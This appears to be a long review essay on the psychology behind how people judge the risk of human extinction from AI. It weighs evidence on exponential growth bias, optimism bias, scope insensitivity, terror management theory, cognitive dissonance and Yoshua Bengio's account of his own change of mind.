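Researchers have found the bias repeatedly since the 1970s, even in people with advanced training in mathematics. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval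 of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports two more experiments by the same team, in which people who worked through the arithmetic step by step showed less bias and more support for social distancing.

Knowing about the bias isn't enough to prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of participants who had to estimate case numbers expected other people to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. They did better when the researchers gave them doubling times instead of daily growth rates.

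Trippenbach and colleagues believe this bias makes scenarios of very fast AI progress feel unrealistic, but the experiments they cite were not about AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also warns that society may be misjudging exponential growth. It starts from a doubling of AI capabilities every seven months and projects that by 2030 AI will be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A reader who finds that figure hard to believe may understand the arithmetic but doubt that the doubling will continue.

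There are good reasons for that doubt. Many things grow exponentially for a while and then level off, as coronavirus infections did. The early part of this S-shaped curve looks just like endless doubling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted such a curve to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. On their fit, growth had already passed its fastest point. They want to show that the same data can support very different futures, not to make a forecast, and a few strong new models could shift their own curve a long way.

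To test whether people expect AI progress to slow down because they underestimate exponential growth, a researcher could ask them what a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every four months will reach in two years. Anyone who correctly answers 64 and still expects a slowdown has a different reason for expecting it.

Forecasting contests give some direct evidence about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two difficult tests, one of them in mathematics. It reports that progress was faster than they expected, that they guessed too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and that AI experts guessed even lower. Exponential growth bias may not be the cause, because a test score can't keep doubling once it nears 100%, but the errors were in the direction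 you would expect from that bias.

### Optimism about oneself

The psychologist Neil Weinstein found that people think bad events are less likely to happen to them than to others, and good events more likely. The usual explanation, according to *Temporal aspects of unrealistic optimism and robustness of this bias*, is that such beliefs reduce stress and anxiety. If so, people might play down the risk of extinction because thinking about it is unpleasant.

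Most people can rate their own risk as below average without any wishful thinking, because it can be true. If ten people in a hundred smoke and each has a 50% chance of getting a disease, while the other ninety have no chance of getting it, the average risk is 5% and ninety people are below it. For a rare good event, the same arithmetic makes most people look pessimistic, because they correctly say their chances are below average. Real optimists would be hopeful about the good event too.

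In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris and colleagues used this difference to test Weinstein's finding. They followed his design as closely as they could and took 26 of their 40 life events from it. The results table in the 2017 *Correction* to their paper shows that students thought themselves more likely than others to own a home, which they considered common, but less likely to live past ninety, which they considered rare. The researchers found no evidence that wishes biased the students' estimates. So the pattern Weinstein reported reappears, but the popular explanation for it is in doubt.

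Optimism bias has another problem as an explanation for doubts about AI. Weinstein's participants compared themselves with other people, but in an extinction everyone would die, so no one could expect to fare better than others. Critch's version avoids this problem. He suggests that developers may think their own system is safer than their competitors', or may accept that it could harm some people but never imagine that it could kill the developers themselves. Researchers could test the first suggestion by asking staff at several AI companies to rate the safety of one another's models.

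### Large numbers and the loss of everyone

People's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. In the best-known experiment, three groups said how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. Another is that they pay for the satisfaction of having done something good, which is the same however many birds they save.

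Yudkowsky cites similar results for polluted lakes in Ontario and wilderness areas in the American West, so the finding extends beyond birds. People do respond a little when the numbers change enough. When researchers raised the stated death rate from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of about 600, the amount people would pay to reduce it rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

Yudkowsky also thinks that extinction puts people into a "different mode of thinking". He complains that people who would never hurt a child respond to the idea by saying that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. Few people hold such views. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports two American surveys in which about 7% said that extinction within a hundred years would be good, about two thirds said it would be bad, and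 the rest said it would be neither.

Most people may agree that extinction is bad without thinking it much worse than other enormous disasters. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) with a survey experiment adapted from a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, but only the second includes the loss of every future generation, so the researchers counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

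Of the British participants who had ranked the outcomes as expected, 23% chose the second difference. Other groups answered different versions of the question. The share was 44% when the victims were zebras, 47% when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and 50% when the question included a short reminder of the long-term consequences. It was 77% when the researchers told people that the survivors' descendants would live on for a very long time in a future better "in every conceivable way". An American sample showed a similar pattern, with the share rising from 19% to 67% for the happy future, though the result for infertility was too weak to rule out chance. Among Oxford students the share rose from 37% to 77%.

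Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and don't think about the future unless prompted. That affects how much weight they give to extinction, but it doesn't explain why anyone would think extinction unlikely. This focus also isn't clearly a mistake, because philosophers disagree about whether it matters morally that future people never exist. The finding suggests that most of these participants, and perhaps the public, would take little comfort in the RAND team's conclusion that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone.

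Coleman and colleagues tried to make the scale of extinction easier to grasp. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before governments should make preventing it their very highest priority. Half of the participants first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. This comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when the researchers asked participants to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and needs such as health care and education, the two groups gave almost the same answers. Insensitivity to scale therefore can't be the whole reason people rank extinction below everyday problems. Some may think that help should go first to people who are suffering now.

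### Dread of new technology

Other research suggests we should expect people to fear AI too much. In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people to rate 30 technologies and activities on nine qualities, including how new they were, how well people understood them, how much control people had over them and whether they could kill many people at once. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* reports that later studies repeatedly found the same broad factors behind such ratings, including dread and how unknown the danger seems. Keynes observes that AI gets the top score on every item in a similar list by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, which also includes delayed harm.

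James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, makes the same point to Broad and Metz. People tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, he says, which is why they think flying is more dangerous than driving when it isn't. AI is poorly understood and seems outside our control, so people worry about it a great deal.

We know that people fear flying too much because we have records of car and plane crashes. We have no such records for extinction by AI, so the research can explain why someone is afraid of it but can't show that they are more afraid than they should be. People can also intensely dread something they consider fairly unlikely. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war. Researchers have begun to use Slovic's method on AI. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* includes AI among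 1,004 possible dangers that people rated, and *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* applies the method to tasks that people might hand over to AI. Both deal with AI as a technology in use, so even very high dread scores wouldn't show how likely people think extinction is.

People who like a technology may make the opposite mistake. In experiments on nuclear power and other technologies, information that made people judge the risks to be higher also made them judge the benefits to be lower, although the two had no logical connection. Participants seemed to rely on a general feeling about the technology, a shortcut known as the affect heuristic. Yudkowsky admits he did this too. When he first thought about new technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it. He concluded only after years of work that the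 most powerful technology might also be the most dangerous. Somebody who finds a chatbot useful could underestimate the danger in this way, while Keynes suggests that a person kept awake by the hum of a new data centre could overestimate it.

### The appeal of a detailed story

A detailed account of how AI takes over can be more convincing than the bare claim that it might, even though every detail is one more thing that has to come true. Judging the more detailed version to be more likely is called the conjunction fallacy. In the classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and concerned about social justice, and asked 88 students to rank statements about her by probability. Of these, 89% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist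 bank teller is a bank teller.

Some critics thought the students had misread the question, taking "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. Yudkowsky answers them with an experiment in which 125 students bet on sequences of colours in rolls of a die and could win $25. 65% of them chose a sequence that contained a shorter one also on offer, though the longer sequence could not come up unless the shorter one did. Professionals make the same mistake. At a forecasting congress, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group, asked about a suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland, gave a higher probability.

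The fallacy should make people overrate scenarios such as AI 2027, a detailed account of very rapid AI progress published in 2025. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues say the same scenario feels unrealistic because readers can't grasp exponential growth. Both effects could be real, and finding out which is larger would require comparing readers of the full scenario with readers of a one-sentence version.

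Detail can make reassurance more persuasive too. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who says a danger is nothing to worry about because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of them would be fatal. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If seven independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is about 48%, which leaves about a 52% chance that at least one fails.

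The argument for AI risk is a chain of claims about goals, power and control, which people may find more convincing than they should. But AI could also cause a catastrophe by several routes, and a person who rules out one may forget the rest.

### Which way people err

There are so many biases that anyone can find one that explains an opponent's view. Yudkowsky warns that readers who learn about biases but look for them only in other people will become slower to respond to evidence. Keynes declines to say whether the optimists or the pessimists are right.

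Surveys offer a rough test of whether the lack of a precedent makes people dismiss extinction. If it does, the public should give lower probabilities than specialists do. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause this century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. The median among 80 specialists in extinction risk was 6%. For AI alone, the median in Rethink Priorities' American survey was about 15%, far above the superforecasters' 0.38%.

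These figures are not evidence that the public underestimates the probability, and some of them may be too high. Coleman and colleagues gave one group of Americans ten to fifteen minutes of training in how to estimate the chance of an event and multiply it by the size of its consequences. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% for an untrained group. The format of the question also matters. In an earlier study, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within a hundred years. Specialists disagree so widely that there is no agreed figure to show that the public's estimates are wrong.

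The case that people underestimate AI is stronger for the speed of its progress. The experiments on doubling and the forecasting contests both suggest that people underestimate how much will change and how soon, although neither shows that fast progress would lead to extinction. This error could matter most for people who told Rethink Priorities that AI was not a threat yet. They may accept that a powerful enough system would be dangerous but overestimate how long it will take to build one.

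## Fear of death, anxiety and avoidance

Some campaigners think people reject the idea that AI could cause human extinction because they can't bear it. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide for people who want to convince others, relies heavily on this explanation. According to the guide, most people first react with "ridicule, denial and disbelief". Admitting the danger is frightening, so they may find it easier to dismiss whoever is warning them. The guide asks campaigners to be kind about this, because people don't do it on purpose.

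The same guide also gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Its author says that people often become afraid only after thinking about the risk for a long time, and that a superintelligent AI doesn't trigger our instinctive fears, such as those of heights or large animals with sharp teeth. If that is right, someone who laughs at the idea on first hearing it isn't frightened yet, so can't be laughing to escape fear. A defender could reply that people block the thought before they notice any fear. Terror management theory is the best-known account of how they might do this.

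### From a reminder of death to a defence of one's beliefs

In *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues (2021) describe the theory, which three of them developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people want to stay alive, as other animals do, but know they will die, which could leave them in constant terror. They control this terror in three ways. They hold a worldview, a set of shared beliefs about what life is for, which often promises that they will live on in heaven or through their family or nation. They gain self-esteem from living up to that worldview, and they have close relationships with people who confirm both the worldview and their self-esteem.

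People respond to a reminder of death in two stages. While they are consciously thinking about death, they may suppress the thought, deny that they are in danger or do something to make themselves safer. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* gives the examples of turning off a news report about the death toll and telling oneself, "I'm not in a high risk group". Once people's attention moves elsewhere, the thought of death stays just outside awareness, and they defend their worldview and self-esteem, even though doing so has no logical connection with staying alive. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone might put it out of mind and, a little later, feel more strongly than before that technology makes life better.

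To test the last step, researchers typically ask half of their participants to describe how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what they think will happen to them as they die. The other participants answer the same questions about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. Everyone then does an unrelated task to take their minds off the subject. Finally, they read one essay that praises the United States and one that criticises it, and rate the writers. If thoughts of death make Americans defend their country, those who wrote about death should prefer the patriotic writer more strongly than the other participants do.

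### How the theory has fared

Hundreds of published experiments reported effects of this kind. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff) reports on 21 American laboratories that repeated the 1994 essay experiment with 2,220 people, to test whether advice from the original researchers makes a replication more likely to succeed. About half of the laboratories designed their own version from published information, and the rest followed a procedure that included detailed advice from several of the original researchers. Neither group found the effect.

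The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one original author said they would not have run the study then. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect may appear only in certain political climates. According to *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience*, supporters of the theory have also objected that the first analysis of the data risked missing a real effect. But Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) report a further set of failures to find the effect in *Not so terrifying after all?*, and Sætrevik and Sjåstad's *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* adds two more failed experiments, one with 101 Norwegians and one with 784 Americans.

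Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed as many as 825 of the older studies. Their statistical methods gave conflicting answers. They concluded that some of the studies had probably detected a real effect, but that most were too small and many individual findings might be spurious. They advised researchers to plan for a correlation of 0.18 (a standardised effect of about 0.37). The average study had only about 28 people per group, so it would detect an effect of that size roughly one time in four. If journals mostly publish the successful experiments, chance will have exaggerated most of the published results.

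*R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a Replication Index blog post by a critic who analysed the same data, is harsher. After allowing for selective publication, he could not rule out that all the significant results were false positives, though he could not show that they were. The possible exceptions were fifteen unusually strong results, but he thought these might come from errors or fraud.

The first step of the theory has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had about 3,400 people in 11 countries write about either death or dental pain and then do a word puzzle. In one version, participants saw the letters COFF followed by two blanks, which they could complete as "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words. The effect was stronger when they did the puzzle immediately than when they first read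 an article about a renovated hotel. Most supporters of the theory would expect the opposite, because they think people suppress thoughts of death at first and become defensive when those thoughts return. Rife and colleagues did not test whether anyone became defensive.

### What this means for extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory to argue that campaigners shouldn't lead with extinction. They think a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" reminds people of their own death, so most will dismiss it and hold on to what they already believe. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject. They cite the theory and related research, including a study of advertising, but didn't measure whether messages about AI make people think of death or become defensive. Extinction did worst in their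 comparison of message themes, but that result can't show that fear of death was the reason.

The failed replications weaken the claim that people who hear an extinction message will cling to their existing beliefs. People may still avoid unpleasant thoughts, a simpler claim that Many Labs 4 did not test. But terror management theory makes no firm prediction about how they will respond to AI risk, since people who are consciously thinking about death may also try to protect themselves. Pyszczynski and colleagues cite surveys in which 92% of people, who had heard a great deal about death during the pandemic, had followed the guidelines for avoiding coronavirus at least to some extent. However, those people had masks, soap and clear instructions, and nobody has an equivalent for AI.

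It is just as hard to predict how people would defend their worldview. Someone who already distrusts technology companies might do so by turning against AI. Pyszczynski and colleagues argue that fear of death influenced both people who thought the coronavirus was a major threat and people who thought it was a minor inconvenience. If the theory can explain both reactions equally well, a campaigner can't use it to predict which one will occur.

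Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain why the same warnings moved people who now work on AI safety. They suggest that these people are unusually able to think about death and remain effective. That may be true, or these people may just have found the argument convincing. A better test would compare a message about extinction with one about a future in which AI takes permanent control and everybody lives. If readers rejected the extinction message more often, and also completed more word fragments as death-related words such as "coffin", fear of death would be a plausible cause.

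### Ways of setting the danger aside

People can avoid a frightening idea without denying it. Denial means rejecting the claim because accepting it would be too distressing. A PauseAI guide gives the example of someone who decides that the scientists warning about AI work for technology companies, belong to a cult or want attention. Its author thinks such explanations appeal to people mainly because they are comforting, but concedes that they have some basis, since companies often lie and many safety researchers do work for AI companies.

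A person who compartmentalises accepts that AI could cause human extinction but keeps the idea apart from the rest of life. SmarterArticles imagines a reader who sees Evan Hubinger's warning that AI could kill everyone, mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. Fatalists may think about the danger more often, but they see no point in resisting it. "Why expend the effort?" asked one person interviewed for Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson's *Risk Denial in the Age of AI* (2026).

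Joking is harder to interpret. An editorial in The Indian Express, *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, grants that AI could well destroy humanity but says it "just needs to get in line" behind nuclear weapons, floods and heat waves. The joke lets the writer mention the danger without sounding frightened. Other jokes are ridicule. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of extinction, Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, compared the doom scenario to "a phoenix rising from a sewer". Hamiel also calls Coxon's claim preposterous and tries to rebut it, so his ridicule can be explained without assuming he is hiding fear. PauseAI's guide points out that ridicule can silence other people who don't want to be laughed at.

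Some people deliberately avoid information, often on good advice. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), the therapists Jenny and Justin Matthews recommend limiting how much people read about AI. They don't object to researching it out of interest, but advise against doing so out of fear. Someone who follows this advice may still believe that AI is dangerous. *Coping with mortality salience* mentions research on terrorism that gives some evidence that fear of death makes people avoid information. Reminders of an attack raised people's anxiety about death and led them to avoid information. This left their attitudes less polarised, which is not what you would expect if they were defending their worldview.

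### Agreeing and carrying on as before

Meier and colleagues looked for denial but mostly found other responses. They interviewed a convenience sample of 13 people from finance, technology, public administration and civil society. Each participant rated eight statements about AI from 1 to 10, read an invented scenario and rated the statements again. After an interview, they read a related newspaper headline and rated the statements a third time. The three scenarios described a discriminatory algorithm, a leak of personal data and a power blackout. The researchers made them alarming to provoke fear and, with it, denial.

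| Statement | Before | After the scenario | After the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my well-being | 4.67 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| AI is good for humanity | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| AI presents significant risks to privacy | 7.92 | 8.75 | 8.83 |
| Companies need stricter regulation | 8.25 | 9.42 | 9.33 |

The participants became more worried, and few denied the risks outright. They knew about several dangers but avoided thinking about them because they saw no alternative or felt they had no control. The researchers call this "reluctant acceptance".

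The study is too small to show how common this attitude is. These averages are possible only if twelve people answered, so one person's ratings seem to be missing. The study had no control group, and participants who had just read about an AI disaster could easily guess how their answers were expected to change. None of the scenarios involved extinction. Participants also rated the statement that AI poses no real threat to humanity, but the researchers report significant changes only for four other statements. Their interpretation is also questionable, because they attribute one participant's confidence about AI to optimism bias and other participants' worries to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. By that reasoning, they could call almost any opinion about AI biased.

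Reluctant acceptance fits a wider pattern in which people agree that AI may kill everyone and carry on as before. PauseAI's guide compares them to people caught in disasters, who often behave as if life were still normal. It cites survivors of the attacks of 11 September 2001, who waited six minutes on average before leaving the World Trade Center. About a thousand people stopped to shut down their computers or finish office tasks. The comparison is imperfect, because the survivors could leave by the stairs and most people who worry about AI have no obvious way out.

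The Indian Express compares people who fear AI but still use chatbots to a smoker who knows the harm and lights up anyway. The comparison is imperfect because a smoker who quits greatly reduces his own risk, while someone who gives up chatbots has almost no effect on the risk of extinction. Using chatbots is also consistent with fearing AI, since a program can be useful now even if its successors turn out to be deadly. SmarterArticles reports that in a Yahoo News survey in which most Americans thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

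Some people who tell a pollster that AI could cause human extinction probably don't believe it very strongly. They may have thought about it for a few seconds and chosen "somewhat likely" because it sounded reasonable. Their private behavior would be better evidence of belief than whether they join a march, since people can prepare for a disaster even when they see no way to prevent it. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon told the BBC that some of his former colleagues were making contingency plans and had looked at property in the countryside. That suggests they meant what they said. But failing to prepare isn't good evidence of disbelief, since a person who was sure that everyone would die might see no point in moving to the country.

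People may also believe the claim but see nothing useful to do about it, as Ron Theusch, the truck driver from Minnesota, said of his own worries. The sociologist Sherry Turkle compares the feeling to depression about climate change. In The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, she says people sense that something is badly wrong, but action may seem futile. If people do nothing because they see no useful step, they will probably take one when somebody offers it. If they are avoiding the subject, many will probably refuse even an easy and effective step that requires them to think about extinction.

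It can also be reasonable not to dwell on a danger one can't change. Jenny Matthews advises people to put their energy into what they can control until there is "more concrete, undeniable information". That is sound advice for someone kept awake by worry, but it is risky for society, because undeniable proof that AI can kill everyone might arrive too late. One person loses almost nothing by ignoring the subject, since one person's efforts make so little difference, but if everyone reasons this way, nobody will press governments to act. The same problem arises with voting, and it doesn't depend on fear of death.

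### Whether anxiety can produce belief

Anxiety could also make people believe in the danger. Hamiel suggests something like this when he says Coxon is breathing the fumes of an "AI psychosis factory". Hamiel is diagnosing a stranger from his public statements, as campaigners do when they tell a sceptic that he is in denial.

*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review by a South Korean psychiatrist, gives a more careful version. It suggests that fear of an AI catastrophe may be stronger in people who tend to expect the worst from uncertain events and find uncertainty hard to tolerate. Jo does not treat anxiety about AI as a separate disorder, and she says there is only limited evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms. The one correlation she describes in detail, from 217 Romanian adults, is between anxiety and stress from using technology in general. It doesn't show whether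 anxious people are more likely to expect extinction.

*«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*, in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire who has obsessive-compulsive disorder. She thought about AI almost continuously for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. She said her mind tricks her into feeling that she will be safe as long as she keeps thinking about a danger. Her anxiety made her pay more attention to AI rather than avoid it. But she had read the predictions first, so her anxiety may have prolonged her worry without causing her to believe them.

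Therapists say they are hearing more about AI, though mostly not about extinction. Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial y por qué preocupa* (2026) quotes Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's AI Index, as saying that most of the distress concerns more immediate problems. The most common is the fear of losing one's job. About one in four Americans names AI as a source of anxiety, according to Boston 25 News' *Survey*, but that figure comes from Thriveworks, a therapy company, and covers every kind of worry about AI.

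At a workshop in Oregon, the therapist Rachel Wood asked a group of psychologists whether their clients raised existential concerns about AI, and about half said yes, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. A psychologist with only one such client could have said yes. Therapists also use "existential" for worries about meaning and identity, so the concerns may not have been about extinction. Wood says her own clients often grieve over how fast and irreversibly the world is changing. Tracy Foose, a psychiatrist near San Francisco, told the Washington Post that she felt a kind of existential terror when she learned that companies could copy her face and voice, according to Infobae.

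Some people who accept the risk are distressed by it. PauseAI's guide says its author felt stressed and anxious while writing it, partly from fear of the end of the world and partly from the pressure to do something about it. It adds that this stress can motivate people or paralyse them. Coxon says that people building the technology are "genuinely frightened". To find out how common such distress is, researchers would have to ask the same people about their risk estimates and their symptoms of anxiety. They would have to ask more than once to see which came first.

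Jo advises clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat. When a patient fears losing their job, the clinician can at least look at what is happening in that occupation. Specialists' estimates of the risk of extinction differ too widely to serve as a standard, so a clinician can tell whether fear of extinction is keeping a patient awake or away from work, but not whether it is excessive.

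## Cognitive dissonance, careers, status and group loyalty

Apart from any fear of their own deaths, people who build AI have a reason to resist the warnings: if the warnings are right, their work may be doing great harm. An engineer at an AI company who believes her work does good, for example, faces a conflict when she hears that it may kill people. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that such conflicts cause discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, and that people try to relieve it.

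The engineer can do this in at least four ways. She can leave, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, or move to work that makes AI safer. She can decide that the danger is small. Or she can stay and tell herself that her presence makes things safer, since the company would otherwise hire someone less careful. She could lose her salary, colleagues and years of expertise if she leaves or changes her work, but she loses nothing straight away by changing her mind. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of a man who eats meat against his own values and convinces himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals.

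The engineer may be right that the danger is small, or that a careful person in her job reduces it. The theory also doesn't predict how she will resolve her discomfort. Evan Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic despite his high estimate of the risk. A psychologist could interpret his staying, Coxon's leaving and a colleague's doubts as responses to the same discomfort.

### From a boring task to tuition fees

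*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) describes the classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, which involved dull tasks rather than danger. Male students at Stanford University spent half an hour loading and unloading a tray of spools, then another half hour turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter paid some of them either $1 or $20 (over $200 in today's money) to tell the next student that the tasks had been fun. An interviewer who didn't know how much each student had been paid then asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to 5. The average was −0.45 among students who hadn't lied, −0.05 among those paid $20 and 1.35 among those paid $1.

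Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 is a good reason to tell a small lie, so the students who received it felt little conflict. A dollar isn't much of a reason, and the students who lied for it could feel better by deciding that they had enjoyed the tasks. Each group had only 20 students after the researchers dropped 11 people. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group, including two who told the next student that the tasks were boring. Leaving out people who refuse to lie can create a false effect, because they may have the firmest opinions.

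If the explanation is right, the best-paid employees at AI companies should have the least need to talk themselves out of doubts about their work, because high pay is already a good reason to do it. People who think money causes complacency would expect the reverse. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Anthropic's recent stock market listing made many of its employees millionaires and some of them billionaires. A researcher could test the prediction by comparing them with people who do the same work but joined too late to get rich.

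Later experiments mostly varied choice instead of money. People who freely agree to write an essay against their own opinion should feel more dissonance than people who are ordered to write it, and should change their opinion more. To test this, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most laboratories, the unpopular policy was higher tuition fees. A third of the students had to write in favour of the policy, a third wrote in favour after a reminder that they could refuse, and a third wrote about other university policies. Afterwards, everyone rated their support for the unpopular policy from 1 to 9.

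| Essay | Average support |
|---|---|
| In favour, free to refuse | 2.60 |
| In favour, under instruction | 2.66 |
| About other policies | 2.14 |

The reminder made students feel much freer to refuse, but it did not change how much they supported the policy. Writing the essay did, with a standardised effect of 0.26. Students who argued for the policy also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, as the theory predicts. Willem Sleegers, who helped to lead the project, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that this result tends to support the theory's central idea. But the students who felt worst supported the policy least, which is hard to explain if discomfort made people change their minds. Students who wrote the essay may instead have been persuaded by the arguments they thought of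 for higher fees. Festinger and Carlsmith knew of that explanation in 1959, from earlier experiments in which people improvised speeches.

Critics of the replication noticed that students who had no choice rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that some earlier experiments reported the effect despite even higher ratings. They don't claim to have disproved the theory, but they found the older evidence poor. Of the hundred or so earlier studies of this kind that they list, none had registered its analysis plan in advance, and most had fewer than 25 people in each group. They also complain that dissonance theory allows so many ways to relieve discomfort that almost any result can fit it, the same problem as with the engineer.

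The evidence still supports a more modest claim, that people who argue for a position move a little towards it. An employee who writes every day about the benefits of her company's models may therefore come to think better of them. The students moved about half a point and still strongly opposed the policy. But they wrote for five minutes at most, and a ten-year career could have a much larger effect or work differently. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, looks for evidence in military conscription and fraternity hazing, where people commit far more time.

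### Yoshua Bengio's explanation of his own delay

The most detailed first-hand account from an AI researcher is Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, written in the summer of 2023. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of AI. He understood the argument but carried on with his own research, which aimed to make AI better at deliberate reasoning. He thought regulation might be needed against discrimination and autonomous weapons, and he was glad that other people studied AI safety, but he says he was "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

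When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two it had impressed him. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, and he now gave a 90% chance that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He signed an open letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4 and began to read more about AI safety. He writes that this was painful because researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, and will take comfort in reassuring arguments rather than face the possibility that they have done harm. In an interview with TIME, he compared the experience to learning that you have been building a bomb.

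Evidence can explain much of Bengio's change of mind. He thought dangerous AI was a long way off when the systems in his laboratory were incompetent, and he changed his mind within months of seeing a competent one. Other details are harder to explain by evidence alone. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he knew some of the arguments but didn't take them seriously until he thought about his children's future, which is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Thinking about it may have made him care more about a risk he already accepted, or stop avoiding the question.

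Bengio is also recalling his earlier thinking after changing his mind. People who now find an argument convincing may struggle to remember why they once didn't, and may blame bias for what was a reasonable judgement at the time. Bengio acknowledges that biases probably still affect his thinking, and he asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

### Money, identity and the fear of looking foolish

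Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety, has described five psychological reasons for dismissing the risk, illustrating each with an invented character. A manager avoids thinking about the danger because he hopes AI will make him rich, and he couldn't mention it in public because his employer would object. A scientist who learned as a child to deny painful things gets angry when a journalist asks about extinction. A young researcher hears the manager and the scientist speak confidently at a conference and drops the slides on extinction from her talk. A podcast host can't picture how AI would kill anyone. A programmer stops listening to people who warn about AI because he thinks they sound like the environmental activists who annoy him.

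Ivanov grants that there are also rational arguments against the risk. His characters make the reasons for resisting the idea easy to understand, but because he invented them, they aren't evidence that real sceptics think this way. The scientist and the podcast host illustrate fear and the lack of examples, which have their own explanations. One reader thought most of the five were kinds of motivated reasoning, weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. That fits the manager's private thoughts but not his public silence, because he could be quite worried and still tell a journalist that everything is under control.

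Three motives in these stories are easy to confuse, but each would respond to something different. A financial interest should disappear if the person sells her shares and changes jobs. Professional identity would remain, since even a retired scientist wants his life's work to have been good. Fear of ridicule should fade once respected colleagues say they are worried too.

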